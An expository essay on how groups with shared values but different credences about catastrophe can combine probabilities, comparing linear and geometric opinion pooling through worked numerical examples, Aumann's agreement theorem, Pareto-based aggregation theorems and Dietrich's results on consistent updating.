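# Acting together when parties disagree about the probability of catastrophe

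## The decision problem: same values, different probabilities

Groups often have to choose one course of action while their members disagree about how likely it is to end in disaster. The directors of a company or the scientists on an advisory board may want the same things and agree on how bad a disaster would be, but still disagree about whether to go ahead. Eder points out in *Disagreement in a Group* that such decisions can be hard even when the members agree on the value of every outcome, because they hold different credences (personal probabilities for the same event). Statisticians, economists and philosophers have worked since at least the 1960s on opinion pooling, which seeks rules for combining several people's probabilities into one. The dispute over catastrophic failure of advanced AI has the same form, and published estimates differ widely.

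To decide whether to act, the parties need to compare their combined probability of disaster with the probability above which the action stops being worthwhile.

### A numerical example

Two parties, A and B, must decide together whether to proceed with a project or hold back. Holding back has a value of 0. Proceeding has a value of 1 if all goes well and −19 if it ends in catastrophe, so one catastrophe would cancel nineteen successes. If p is the probability of catastrophe, the expected value of proceeding is

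(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−19) = 1 − 20p.

Party A puts p at 0.2%, so for A, proceeding has an expected value of 0.96, almost as good as certain success. Party B puts p at 20%, which gives an expected value of −3.0. A therefore wants to proceed and B wants to hold back, and each is right given its own estimate of p.

The decision threshold is the probability of catastrophe at which proceeding and holding back have equal expected value. Setting 1 − 20p equal to zero gives 5%. More generally, if success brings a gain g and catastrophe a loss l, both measured against holding back, the two options tie when (1 − p)g = pl, and so

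threshold = g / (g + l).

The threshold depends only on the ratio of loss to gain. It is one in twenty when the loss is 19 times the gain, and one in a hundred when the loss is 99 times the gain.

A and B disagree about whether to act because the 5% threshold lies between their credences. The hundredfold gap between those credences would not be enough by itself. If the loss were only 3, the threshold would be 25% and both would proceed, even though they would still disagree about the probability. If A's credence were 6%, both would hold back.

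### What shared values assume

A and B have shared values, meaning that they assign the same utility to every outcome (0, 1 and −19) and differ only in their credences. This is a strong assumption, because they must agree on which events count as a catastrophe, how many ordinary successes would make up for one, and whose gains and losses count. Both must also rank actions by expected value, so any aversion to risk is already included in the utilities.

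Real parties rarely fit this description. A firm that would collect most of the gain and bear little of the loss, for example, has a higher threshold than its neighbours. The parties' choices alone do not show whether they share a threshold. Suppose B held A's credence of 0.2% but put the loss at 600 instead of 19. B's threshold would drop to about 0.17%, and B would hold back, as it does with a credence of 20% and a loss of 19. An onlooker who saw only the refusal could not tell whether B thought catastrophe more likely or minded it more. Assuming shared values removes this second source of conflict, so any remaining conflict comes from the probabilities.

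### Two averages and two decisions

The simplest way to combine two probabilities is to average them. Linear averaging takes the weighted arithmetic mean of the parties' credences, where each party's weight is its share of influence on the result and the weights sum to one. With equal weights, A's 0.2% and B's 20% average to 10.1%. That is twice the threshold, so a group acting on this average holds back.

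Geometric averaging raises each party's credence to the power of that party's weight, multiplies the results, and rescales them so that the probabilities of all the outcomes sum to one. With equal weights, the first two steps give √(0.002 × 0.2) = 0.02 for catastrophe and √(0.998 × 0.8) ≈ 0.894 for a safe outcome. These sum to 0.914, so rescaling gives a probability of catastrophe of 0.02 / 0.914 ≈ 2.2%, and a group acting on that figure proceeds. For a yes-or-no event, taking the geometric mean of the odds gives the same result. A's odds on catastrophe are 1 to 499 and B's are 1 to 4, so their geometric mean is about 1 to 45.

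| Whose probability | Probability of catastrophe | Expected value of proceeding | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party A | 0.2% | 0.96 | Proceed |
| Party B | 20% | −3.0 | Hold back |
| Linear average, equal weights | 10.1% | −1.02 | Hold back |
| Geometric average, equal weights | 2.2% | 0.56 | Proceed |

So the choice of average can decide the action, even after the parties have agreed to meet halfway. Linear averaging works with absolute differences, and A's estimate is already so close to zero that lowering it hardly changes the result. If A's estimate fell from 0.2% to one in a million, the linear average would move from 10.1% to 10.0%. Geometric averaging works with ratios, so the same change would lower the geometric average from 2.2% to 0.05%.

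Unequal weights do not remove the problem. The group holds back once B's weight exceeds about 24% under linear averaging, or about 68% under geometric averaging. For every weight in between, the two methods lead to opposite decisions, and the parties may well dispute the weights too. Eder treats a member's weight as a measure of their competence relative to the other members. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, distinguish this from a procedural view, on which the group's opinion should represent its members fairly. On that view, equal weights may be the natural choice even where some members know more.

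The result of geometric averaging can also depend on how finely the possibilities are divided. Elkin and Pettigrew (2024) illustrate this in *Opinion Pooling* with two weather forecasters. Both put the chance of no rain at one half, but they divide the other half differently between heavy and light rain. If the group averages over "rain" and "no rain", the pooled chance of no rain stays at one half. If it averages over heavy rain, light rain and no rain, the pooled chance of no rain rises slightly, although neither forecaster thinks no rain is that likely.

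The same thing can happen to A and B. Suppose A divides its 0.2% into 0.19% for an accident and 0.01% for sabotage, and B divides its 20% into 1% and 19%. Geometric averaging over the three outcomes then puts the total probability of catastrophe at about 1.0%, less than half the earlier figure, though neither party has changed its total. Linear averaging gives 10.1% with or without the division. Parties who choose the geometric method must therefore first agree on a list of outcomes.

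### Revising beliefs, compromising, and agreeing only on the act

People who argue about averaging do not always have the same purpose in mind. A and B could each change what they believe, keep their beliefs but act on a group probability, or agree on what to do and leave the probability unsettled.

Philosophers have mostly debated belief revision between epistemic peers, people with the same evidence and equal ability to judge it. Elkin and Pettigrew retell David Christensen's example of two friends who calculate their share of a restaurant bill, one getting $43 and the other $45. Christensen holds that each should now find the two answers equally credible. Adam Elga defends a general version, the equal weight view. Thomas Kelly at first defended a steadfast position, on which someone who has weighed the evidence correctly may keep their original belief. He later came to think that the right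 response depends on all the evidence, including what the disagreement reveals about either side's reasoning.

If A and B gave equal weight to each other's judgment and averaged linearly, each would put the probability at 10.1%. A would then want to hold back too, so no conflict would remain. But each may doubt that the other is a peer. Jennifer Lackey gives the example of a colleague who denies that two and two make four. His denial is a reason to doubt him rather than the sum. To a party at 0.2%, someone who says 20% may look a little like that colleague, and the party at 20% may have the same suspicion about the party at 0.2%.

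A group probability for action does not require members to change their own opinions. Dietrich and List call it a compromise, as opposed to a consensus, and members use it only when they represent the group or act for it. Eder likewise allows members to keep their credences while they act together on the agreed figure. But each party still judges the result by its own beliefs. If the group acts on 10.1% and holds back, A believes it has given up 0.96. If the group acts on 2.2% and proceeds, B expects a loss of 3. A party may therefore have good reason to refuse a formula that looks fair.

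Elkin and Pettigrew also discuss group opinions that are a set of probabilities instead of a single one. For A and B, the set might run from 0.2% to 20%. This range doesn't misrepresent either party's view, but the threshold falls inside it, so the group still needs a rule for choosing.

A and B can agree on what to do without agreeing on a single probability for the group. They might vote, toss a coin, run the project on a smaller scale, or trade a concession on this decision for one on the next. Each party can endorse the arrangement for reasons that the other rejects. Whether a party should endorse it depends largely on what happens if they reach no agreement.

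### Aumann's agreement theorem

According to a well-known argument, A and B should never need a compromise. Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have the same priors, and their posteriors for some event are common knowledge between them, then those posteriors must be equal. A prior is the probability a person assigns before receiving any private information, and a posterior is the probability they hold afterwards. The result holds even if the two people have learned entirely different things and neither knows what the other has learned.

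*Generalising Aumann's Agreement Theorem* (Leifer and Duarte, 2022) defines common knowledge in levels: everyone knows the fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Aumann showed with a small example that the first level is not enough to rule out disagreement. The example has four equally likely states of the world, a, b, c and d, and an event that happens in a and d. Person 1 can tell only whether the state is one of the first two or one of the last two. Person 2 can tell only whether or not it is d. If the true state is a, person 1 gives the event a probability of 1/2, person 2 gives it 1/3, and each knows the other's figure. But person 2 cannot rule out c, and in c person 1 would not know whether person 2's figure was 1/3 or 1. Person 2 therefore does not know that person 1 knows person 2's figure, so the figures are not common knowledge and the two can continue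 to disagree.

To prove this, suppose the posteriors are common knowledge. Then there is a set of states, C, that both people know contains the true state, and throughout C person 1 would give the event the same probability, q₁, whatever person 1 had observed. The probability of the event given C, calculated from the prior, is an average of the probabilities person 1 would give after each possible observation in C, so it is also q₁. The same reasoning for person 2 gives q₂. Because the two share a prior, q₁ = q₂.

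Aumann's illustration uses a coin of unknown bias. Two people start by treating every bias as equally likely, and each privately sees one toss. One sees heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3. The other sees tails and puts it at 1/3. When they exchange these estimates, each can infer what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. The result equals the average of their estimates only because the tosses differed. Had both seen heads, each would have announced 2/3 and then moved up to 3/4. Honest Bayesians (people who update their probabilities by the rules of probability theory) treat each other's estimates as evidence, and the combined evidence can support a probability outside the range of those estimates.

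If neither party knows how many tosses the other saw, one exchange may not be enough, and they must keep announcing revised figures until these match. In *The Complexity of Agreement*, Aaronson found that the number of messages needed to reach close agreement with high probability depends on how close and how probable the parties want agreement to be, not on how much they know. He had expected that such a conversation might take impossibly long. His result also implies that once A has told B "0.2%", A should expect B's revised figure to be 0.2% on average, perhaps a little higher or lower depending on what else B knows. Real arguments are far from the theorem in this respect, since few people who state their opinion in a dispute expect their opponents' revised opinions to match it on average.

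### Why disputes persist

Because the length of the conversation is not the main obstacle, Aaronson returns to the common prior. John Harsanyi had argued that rational people with exactly the same information have no basis for holding different probabilities. Aumann observed that his own theorem might count as evidence against this view, because people who respect each other's opinions do disagree. He did not think the evidence conclusive, because each may suspect the other of systematic bias. *Conditional Probability Spaces and the Structure of Agreement* (2026) replaces the common prior with several simpler conditions, including that two people with the same information assign the same probabilities. This is the condition to examine for A and B. If they would arrive at the same number after reading the same reports and running the same tests, their gap is a gap in information, and talking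 should close it. If they would still be at 0.2% and 20%, the theorem gives neither a reason to change their estimate.

The remaining assumptions can fail too. *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (2015) lists several that Aumann's proof uses but his theorem does not state, such as common knowledge that each person updates by the standard rule. Small failures may have limited effect, since *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (2026) extends the result to approximate common knowledge.

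A more serious problem is that when a group acts on an average, its members have a motive to exaggerate. If A and B have agreed on geometric averaging with equal weights, B can announce 60% instead of 20%, which raises the average from 2.2% to 5.2% and changes the decision. Knowing this, A has less reason to treat B's number as evidence.

Shared experience may produce agreement where conversation cannot. *Change My View?* (2026) discusses, alongside Aumann's theorem, a result by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins. They showed that two Bayesians whose priors are not dogmatic come to agree about the future if they observe the same complete and infinite sequence of evidence. Weather forecasters get something close to such a sequence, but parties deciding about an unprecedented catastrophe do not, and they have to choose before much of the evidence is in.

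Aumann wrote that reconciling two people's probabilities makes sense when it is an implicit way of exchanging information, but not when the difference lies in "innate" priors. If A and B have already told each other everything they know and still differ, neither can defend an average of their probabilities as a summary of their evidence. Averaging then needs some other justification, and the usual candidate is the requirement that a group never reject an option all its members prefer.

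## Why unanimous preferences lead to averaging

The unanimity condition, which economists call the Pareto condition, requires that a group never reject an option all its members prefer. It applies only where the parties already agree, but it still limits how the group can combine their credences. If the parties share the same values, and the group ranks options by expected value and satisfies the condition for every possible pair of options, then its probability must be a linear average of the parties' credences. A group that uses geometric averaging will sometimes reject an option that every member prefers.

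*Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (2019) traces linear averaging back at least to a 1961 paper by Stone. McConway derived it from axioms in 1981. In 1995 the economist Philippe Mongin derived it from Pareto-type conditions in two papers, one written alone and the other with De Meyer.

### The theorem and its proof

The theorem uses a set of possible states of the world, meaning facts that the parties' choice does not affect. One state might be that the project would end in catastrophe if it went ahead. An act has a utility v(s) in each state s, and the parties agree on these utilities. If a party's credence in state s is p(s), the act's expected value for that party is the sum of p(s)v(s) over all states. The group calculates expected values in the same way from its own probabilities, p₀(s).

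The unanimity condition then holds for all possible acts exactly when there are weights w₁, …, wₙ, none of them negative and together equal to one, such that in every state

p₀(s) = w₁p₁(s) + … + wₙpₙ(s).

Half of the proof is short. If the group's probability is a weighted average of the parties' probabilities, then the group's expected value for any act is the average of the parties' expected values, with the same weights. So if every party assigns a higher expected value to one act than to another, the group does too.

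For the other half, we can treat each list of probabilities as a point in space. With two parties, the linear averages are the points on the straight line between them. With more parties, they fill the smallest shape without dents that contains everyone's point. If the group's point lies outside this shape, the separating hyperplane theorem guarantees a flat surface with the shape on one side and the group's point on the other. This means that some act has a list of payoffs v whose expected value is above a constant c for every party but below c for the group.

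Subtracting c from the payoff in every state lowers each party's expected value, and the group's, by exactly c, because probabilities sum to one. Each party now expects a gain from the act and prefers it to doing nothing, but the group expects a loss and rejects it. If the payoffs are too large to be realistic, dividing them all by the same number leaves the conflict in place.

The proof uses acts with any pattern of payoffs, but simple bets are enough if the states can be divided finely. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, notes that in Leonard Savage's standard framework for decisions under uncertainty, linear averaging is equivalent to a rule about events alone, which requires the group to think one event more probable than another whenever every party does. *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences* (2026) also derives a combination of the parties'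 credences with weights that sum to one, but from a different condition, restricted sovereignty.

*Bounded arbitrage and nearly rational behavior* (2022) and *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) both relax the unanimity condition slightly and find that the group probability remains close to a linear combination.

### A three-state case

Two other parties, C and D, agree about the probability of catastrophe but disagree about which of two normal states is likely. Someone offers them an act that yields 1 in either normal state and −75 in a catastrophe.

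| Whose probabilities | Normal state 1 | Normal state 2 | Catastrophe | Expected value of the act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party C | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.24 |
| Party D | 9% | 90% | 1% | 0.24 |
| Linear average, equal weights | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1% | 0.24 |
| Geometric average, equal weights | 49.1% | 49.1% | 1.7% | −0.31 |

C and D both want to accept because they each put the probability of catastrophe at 1%, below the act's decision threshold of 1/76, or about 1.3%. A group that uses the geometric average puts the probability at 1.7% and refuses.

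As with the two weather forecasters, the extra 0.7 percentage points come from a disagreement that is irrelevant to the act. Each party thinks one of the normal states is unlikely, so the geometric average for each of those states is only about 0.285 before rescaling, while catastrophe stays at 0.01. The three numbers total 0.579, and rescaling them to sum to one raises the probability of catastrophe along with the others. If C and D disagreed more about the normal states, each giving 98% to a different one and 1% to the other, catastrophe would have a probability of 4.8% under the geometric average, although both parties would still put it at 1%.

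*From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) uses axioms to distinguish linear from geometric averaging. With more than two outcomes, linear averaging is the only method that both keeps any probability distribution all parties share and makes the group's probability for an event depend only on the parties' credences in that event. Geometric averaging has only the first property.

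The conflict cannot arise when there are only two outcomes, because any number between two credences is a linear average of them. For A and B, who put catastrophe at 0.2% and 20%, the geometric average of 2.2% equals a linear average that gives B a weight of about 10%. Using it therefore overrides no unanimous preference, though B may object to the low weight. If A and B divide catastrophe into accident and sabotage, as in the earlier example, their geometric average is no longer a linear average of their credences, and the group will again reject some act that both find acceptable.

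### Weights, and choices between two options

The theorem does not fix the weights. It even allows B a weight of zero, since a group that follows A alone never rejects an option that both prefer. A stronger version of the condition also requires the group to choose an option that one party prefers and nobody opposes. This rules out a zero weight for either of two parties with different credences, but it still allows B a weight of one in a million.

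For A and B, a short calculation gives the critical weights already mentioned. If B's weight is w, the linear average is 0.002 + 0.198w, which reaches the 5% threshold when w = 0.048/0.198, or about 24%. Geometric averaging takes the weighted mean of the logarithms of the odds. These are −6.21 for A, −1.39 for B and −2.94 at the threshold, so B's critical weight is (6.21 − 2.94)/(6.21 − 1.39), or about 68%. Both figures change with the size of the loss:

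| Loss in a catastrophe | Decision threshold | B's critical weight, linear | B's critical weight, geometric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10% | 49% | 83% |
| 19 | 5% | 24% | 68% |
| 99 | 1% | 4% | 34% |

Under linear averaging, a worried party with very little weight can stop a project if its failure would be harmful enough. Even if A's credence were zero, B's critical weight at the 5% threshold would rise only to 25%. Under geometric averaging, a credence of zero from A would make the group probability zero unless B had all the weight.

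The parties must find the weights somewhere else, for example in each side's forecasting record, and they need to keep the same weights from one decision to the next. Suppose the group uses A's credence to decide on the project and proceeds, for a payoff of 1 if the project is safe and −19 if there is a catastrophe. It then uses B's credence to decide on an insurance contract that costs 1.2 if the project is safe and brings in 18 after a catastrophe. B values the contract at 2.64, so the group buys it. Together the two decisions lose 0.2 if the project is safe and 1 if there is a catastrophe, so both parties would have preferred to do nothing.

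However, A and B rank the two options in the original choice in opposite orders, so if they face only that choice, the unanimity condition permits either option. The argument for averaging depends on the other acts that the group might have to judge with the same probabilities, and parties who expect to make only one decision together may not care much about those acts.

*Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013) examines a group whose members agree on utilities but disagree on probabilities. If one act is best for every member, it is also best under every linear average of their probabilities. The paper points out that when members disagree about which act is best, it is not obvious that being best under some average is enough to make an act suitable for the group. Suppose A and B could also run a pilot that gains 0.4 if all goes well and loses 3 in a catastrophe. A prefers to proceed and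 B prefers to hold back, but at the equal-weight linear average of 10.1%, the pilot has the highest expected value, about 0.06. The pilot might be a sensible compromise, but the unanimity condition gives no reason to prefer it to proceeding or holding back.

### When values differ too

John Harsanyi proved a matching result in 1955 for parties who share credences but differ in their values. If such a group maximises expected utility and satisfies the unanimity condition, it must use a weighted average of the individual utilities, as Pivato and Tchouante (2024) explain in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*. Parties who differ in both credences and values generally cannot average their credences and their utilities separately without breaking the unanimity condition.

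The reason is visible in one formula. Let two parties have utilities u₁ and u₂ and credences p₁ and p₂. If the acts can include lotteries, Harsanyi's argument still shows that a group which satisfies the condition must rank acts by a weighted sum of the parties' expected utilities, with weights a and b. An outcome x in state s therefore contributes

a·p₁(s)·u₁(x) + b·p₂(s)·u₂(x).

If the parties share values, u₁ and u₂ are the same function, and the expression becomes (a·p₁(s) + b·p₂(s))·u(x), which is linear averaging again. If their values differ, the weight on the first party's utility relative to the second's is a·p₁(s) to b·p₂(s), which changes from state to state. A group with one settled set of values needs the same ratio in every state. Apart from some special cases, the ratio is constant only if the parties' credences are identical or one of the weights is zero.

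If A and B had different values and the group set a equal to b, A's values would count for about 1.25 times as much as B's in the state where the project is safe, and a hundredth as much in the state where it ends in catastrophe.

In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs* (1979), Hylland and Zeckhauser proved an early theorem of this kind. They assumed that the group's beliefs depend only on the members' beliefs, that its values depend only on the members' values, and that the group adopts any belief all members share. They also assumed that the group's choices are always Pareto optimal, meaning that no alternative would be better for one member without being worse for another. Only dictatorial rules for combining beliefs meet all these conditions. Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish gave a two-person version in 1989. Mongin's *The Paradox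 of the Bayesian Experts* summarises his results in Savage's framework, where weak forms of the unanimity condition lead to dictatorship and the strong form rules out every rule unless the parties have identical probabilities or identical utilities.

*Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) gives an example in which two politicians, Ann and Bob, are considering a reform. In one state of the world it gives Ann 30 and Bob −70, and in the other it gives Ann −70 and Bob 30. The status quo gives both zero. To simplify the paper's example, suppose that each assigns an 80% probability to the state in which they gain. Each then expects 10 from the reform, so both want it. But their average payoff is −20 in either state, so a group that gives their utilities equal weight must reject the reform whatever probability it assigns to each state.

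Less precise beliefs help only a little. Danan, Gajdos, Hill and Tallon (2016) studied parties who each hold a set of probability distributions instead of one. The group can then respect everyone's values as long as at least one distribution belongs to every party's set. Nakamura (2026), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, also lets parties find some distributions more plausible than others. In that case, the group must ignore someone unless all the parties share a most plausible distribution, and near agreement is not enough.

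Another way to avoid the impossibility is to let the group's values vary with the state. Mongin shows that this works if utilities may depend on the state without restriction, but then we can no longer infer a party's probabilities from its preferences. When he adds enough structure to make that inference possible, a more limited form of the impossibility returns.

Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, accept the shifting ratio and build on it. They consider an agent that acts for several principals with different priors and utilities. To be Pareto optimal, the agent must give more weight over time to the values of the principals whose priors better fit its observations. They see consequences for contracts, treaties and joint ventures as well as for robots. Such an arrangement may be hard to keep to, since the interests of the party who turned out to be wrong come to count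 for less.

### Agreement for incompatible reasons

Mongin concluded that the unanimity condition is at fault. He imagines a poor country whose people all want a bridge to a fast-growing neighbour. One group expects the bridge to bring in foreign goods and customs and end a way of life it considers backward, which it would welcome. The other group thinks the country is too small to attract much attention, and expects a little more convenience with the old way of life intact. Mongin calls this spurious unanimity. He argues that an outside body deciding whether to fund the bridge should look at people's reasons. Here those reasons conflict, so the shared preference gives it no ground for building.

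In an example from *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025), some voters want to approve an amendment and believe that more than two-thirds of voters agree with them. The rest want to reject it and believe the same about their own side. Everyone therefore supports a two-thirds rule, although the two beliefs cannot both be true.

Both examples depend on a conflict of values. Mongin's formal version requires two outcomes that the parties rank in opposite orders, with each party expecting the one it prefers. If A and B share values, no such outcomes exist, so they can't agree to proceed because one hopes for what the other fears.

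The parties could still agree because each lacks what the other knows. Mongin shows this with an urn that holds a few white balls among many black ones. Two people each draw a ball, see only their own, and put it back. Each then reports whether the total number of white balls drawn is more likely to be even or odd. Someone who has drawn a white ball will think the total is probably one, and so odd. If both report odd, an observer can infer that both drew white, so the total is two and their unanimous judgment is wrong. If 1% of the balls were white, both would give an even total a probability of 1%, and every linear average of their credences would also be 1%.

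Suppose C and D both began with 49.5% for each normal state and 1% for catastrophe, and then received separate evidence. C's evidence favoured the first normal state over the second by ten to one, and D's favoured the second over the first by the same ratio. Each still had a credence of 1% in catastrophe. But each normal state fits one piece of evidence badly, while catastrophe fits both tolerably well. If the two pieces of evidence are independent given the true state, together they raise the probability of catastrophe to about 3.0%, so C and D would both refuse the act if they shared their evidence. Geometric averaging raises the probability only to 1.7%, and linear averaging leaves it at 1%.

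So whether the group should follow the parties' shared preference depends on why their credences differ. Mongin notes that the urn objection disappears once the two people hear each other's judgments, because each then works out what the other drew. More complicated cases may need many rounds of exchange, which he connects to Aumann's theorem. If C and D have already compared all their evidence and still read it differently, the group has no hidden information to infer. Refusing the act would then leave each of them 0.24 worse off by its own estimate, with nothing gained. The argument for linear averaging is therefore strongest when the parties have shared all their evidence, and weaker when they must keep some of it secret, as competing firms or rival governments may have to.

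### Narrower versions of the condition

Many economists have responded to Mongin by limiting the cases in which unanimity counts. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) applied the condition only to acts for which all parties give the relevant events the same probabilities. This excludes the bridge and the reform, and it allows the parties to have different values. The group must then use a weighted sum of utilities and, again, a linear average of credences. The narrower condition still applies to the act offered to C and D, because both put catastrophe at 1% and the payoff is the same in either normal state. Geometric averaging therefore violates this condition too.

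Pivato and Tchouante object that the filter does not catch agreement based on separate private information, which Mongin and Pivato had earlier called complementary ignorance. C and D's agreement is an example if their evidence is separate. Pivato and Tchouante also see no reason why one theorem should settle both what the group believes, a question about evidence, and how it weighs its members' interests, a question of ethics, so they use a separate condition for each.

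The condition for values covers only bets on events that people with very different beliefs consider about equally likely. Two forecasters may disagree about tomorrow's temperature but both give its tenth decimal place about a one in ten chance of being a 7. Respecting unanimity over such bets leads to a weighted sum of utilities but does not determine the group's beliefs. The condition for beliefs covers acts with two possible outcomes that all parties rank in the same order. If everyone maximises expected utility, this condition leads to linear averaging of probabilities, without determining the group's values. The act offered to C and D has only two possible payoffs, so the condition for beliefs also covers it.

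Work from 2025 and 2026 has turned to parties who are unsure of their own probabilities. Kurata and Nakamura suppose that Ann and Bob now have the same interests, and that the reform pays each of them 30 in a good state and −70 in a bad one. The reform is at least as good as the status quo if the good state has a probability of at least 70%. Ann thinks the probability is between 60% and 80%, and Bob thinks it is between 20% and 30%, so neither can conclude that the reform meets this threshold. Under an earlier condition from Danan and colleagues, the group could still settle on 80% and go ahead. Kurata and Nakamura rule this out by requiring the group to respect shared doubts as well as shared preferences. For any probability in Ann's range and any in Bob's, the group's set must then include some average of the two. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) proves a similar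 result for parties who are unsure of their utilities.

Others would keep the full unanimity condition. In an earlier version of their paper, Pivato and Tchouante (2022) report that Duffie and Sprumont rejected the strategy of weakening it, partly because beliefs are hard to infer from preferences when utility depends on the state. Sprumont worked directly with the parties' preferences over acts, and in his approach the group no longer maximises expected utility. A group that accepts this does not need a single probability, and the averaging theorem does not apply to it.

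Narrowing the condition does not always lead to linear averaging. Pivato and Tchouante note that Dietrich (2021) obtained a result similar to that of Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, except that the group's beliefs are a geometric average. His version is compatible with Bayesian updating, whereas updating a linear average on new evidence generally gives a different answer from averaging the parties' updated credences.

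## What happens to an average when evidence arrives

When a group has adopted an average of its parties' credences and new evidence arrives, it needs a new figure. It can average the parties' updated credences, or it can update the old average directly. Under linear averaging the two procedures give different answers, so parties who have agreed on equal weights can still disagree about what the new figure should be.

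### A test that both parties trust

Suppose the project is to put a new system into use. A and B have a test that flags 90% of dangerous systems (those that would cause a catastrophe) and 20% of safe ones. A flag is 4.5 times as likely if the system is dangerous, so by Bayes' rule it multiplies each party's odds of catastrophe by 4.5. A clear result is eight times as likely if the system is safe, so it divides the odds by eight.

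| Whose probability of catastrophe | Before the test | After a flag | After a clear result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party A | 0.2% | 0.9% | 0.03% |
| Party B | 20% | 53% | 3.0% |
| Linear average, taken after updating | 10.1% | 27% | 1.5% |
| Linear average, taken first and then updated | 10.1% | 34% | 1.4% |
| Geometric average, in either order | 2.2% | 9.2% | 0.3% |

A clear result would end the dispute by bringing B below the 5% threshold, and the parties could make a promise conditional on it. The dispute would continue after a flag because A, at 0.9%, would still want to proceed. The gap between the parties' probabilities would grow from about 20 percentage points to 52, although B's odds would remain about 125 times A's.

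After a flag, both linear averages are far above the 5% threshold, so the group holds back whichever it uses. But if the loss were about 2.3 instead of 19, the threshold would be about 30%. Before the test, the group would plan to hold back after a flag, because updating its current average on a flag gives 34%. Once the flag came, it would average the parties' updated credences, get 27%, and proceed.

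An outsider could exploit this. Before the test, the group would pay 33 cents for a contract that returns a dollar in a catastrophe, with a full refund if the test does not flag. After a flag, the group would value the contract at 27 cents and sell it back for 28, losing five cents. The outsider can add a small side bet on the test result, at odds the group accepts, so that the group loses money whether or not the test flags.

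Geometric averaging avoids the problem because it works with odds. A flag multiplies both parties' odds by 4.5, and since the weights sum to one, it also multiplies the weighted geometric mean of those odds by 4.5. Averaging and then updating therefore gives the same result as updating and then averaging, a property statisticians call external Bayesianity. This assumes that the parties agree on how likely the evidence is in each state, as A and B do about their test.

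### Dietrich's theorem

Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, asks what a group must do to behave like one rational agent over time. In his example, two gentlemen must decide whether to fight a duel. The first might be stronger, the second might be stronger, or the second might have a better weapon. They then learn that neither has a better weapon. If the group updates the linear average of their earlier credences, the first gentleman's chance of winning becomes 83%, and by the group's averaged values the duel is worth 0.08, so the group should fight. If it averages the gentlemen's updated credences instead, the chance is 72%, the duel is worth −0.19, and the group refuses.

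His theorem assumes that the group always ranks acts by expected utility and that its preferences depend only on its members' current preferences. It adds three conditions:

- When everyone learns the same fact, the group's new preferences must equal its old preferences conditional on that fact.
- When all members assign the same probability to every event and are all indifferent between two acts, the group must be indifferent too.
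- The group's preferences must change continuously as its members' preferences change.

There must also be at least one state that no member rules out, and there must not be exactly two states. With the members' values held fixed, a group can meet all these conditions only by taking a weighted sum of its members' utilities and a geometric average of their credences.

The part of the proof about credences starts with two states, s and t. If everyone learns that one of them is true, each party's opinion reduces to the ratio of its probabilities for s and t. Updating changes neither the parties' ratios nor the group's, so the group's ratio can depend only on the parties' ratios. Now add a third state, u. For each party and for the group, the ratio of s to t times the ratio of t to u equals the ratio of s to u. Dietrich shows that the same function must link the parties' ratios to the group's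 for every pair of states, so this function must preserve products. The only continuous functions that do this raise each party's ratio to a fixed power and multiply the results. The powers must sum to one for the group to keep credences that all its members share, and continuity rules out negative powers.

The theorem fails when there are only two states, because there is no third ratio to connect. If A and B distinguish only between catastrophe and safety, they can learn only which one is true, and linear averaging handles that without difficulty. Adding the test result makes four states, since a dangerous system may or may not be flagged and so may a safe one, and the theorem then applies.

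External Bayesianity, which some other well-behaved rules also satisfy, requires the parties to agree about the test. Dietrich's version of order-independence has the advantage of not requiring this, because it treats the flag as an event to which each party already assigns a probability. Suppose A thinks the test flags 60% of safe systems, while B still thinks 20%. After a flag, the geometric average over the four states rises to 5.5%, whether the parties update before or after averaging. But their disagreement about the test also raises the group's probability of catastrophe from 2.2% to 2.4% before anyone runs it. The average is sensitive to the list of outcomes here, as it was for the weather forecasters.

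With geometric averaging, the group can use evidence that only one party has seen. If only A sees the flag, A gives zero probability to the two states without a flag. The group does too, because any geometric average that includes a zero is zero. The group's probability of catastrophe becomes 9.2%, the same as if B had also seen the flag. Linear averaging would give 10.4%. However, if a party rules out a state by mistake, or merely claims to rule it out, the group rules it out too.

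### Updating against unanimity

Dietrich's unanimity condition is much weaker than the one that led to linear averaging, because it applies only when the parties agree on every probability. C and D disagreed about the normal states, so his condition allows the group to refuse the act they both wanted.

Dietrich defends the weaker condition with an example in which everyone believes that Britain's exit from the European Union will damage its economy. Some believe this because they think government advisers said so and can be trusted. The others think the advisers denied it and were wrong. Dietrich calls this unanimity indirectly spurious because the shared belief depends on conflicting beliefs about the advisers. He conjectures that no acceptable rule can both meet his updating condition and respect unanimity wherever the parties agree on the events that matter to the choice, because any such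 rule would have to follow one member's beliefs alone.

Linear averages, unlike geometric ones, do not depend on how finely the outcomes are divided. Dietrich gives this limited weight, because people who become aware of new possibilities often revise their probabilities for the old ones, which changes the linear average too.

A rule that upsets a group's plans has a serious defect if the group will see several test results before it decides. If the group makes only one decision and already has all the evidence, order-independence matters little, and overriding the group's members may be the greater fault.

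### Weights that follow the predictions

The group can keep linear averaging and update consistently if it lets the weights change. Averaging first and then updating on a flag gave 34%. To get the same figure by averaging the parties' updated credences, the group must raise B's weight from 50% to 63%.

Critch and Russell describe an agent that gives more weight over time to the party whose beliefs better fit its observations. The weights come from their search for plans that are efficient (Pareto optimal) when each party judges them by its own beliefs. If plans may include random choices, every efficient plan maximises a weighted sum of the two parties' expected values. A planner who was unsure whether A or B had the right picture of the world, and used the weights as probabilities, would maximise the same sum. This planner would update by Bayes' rule, so each party's weight changes in proportion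 to the probability it gave to what happened.

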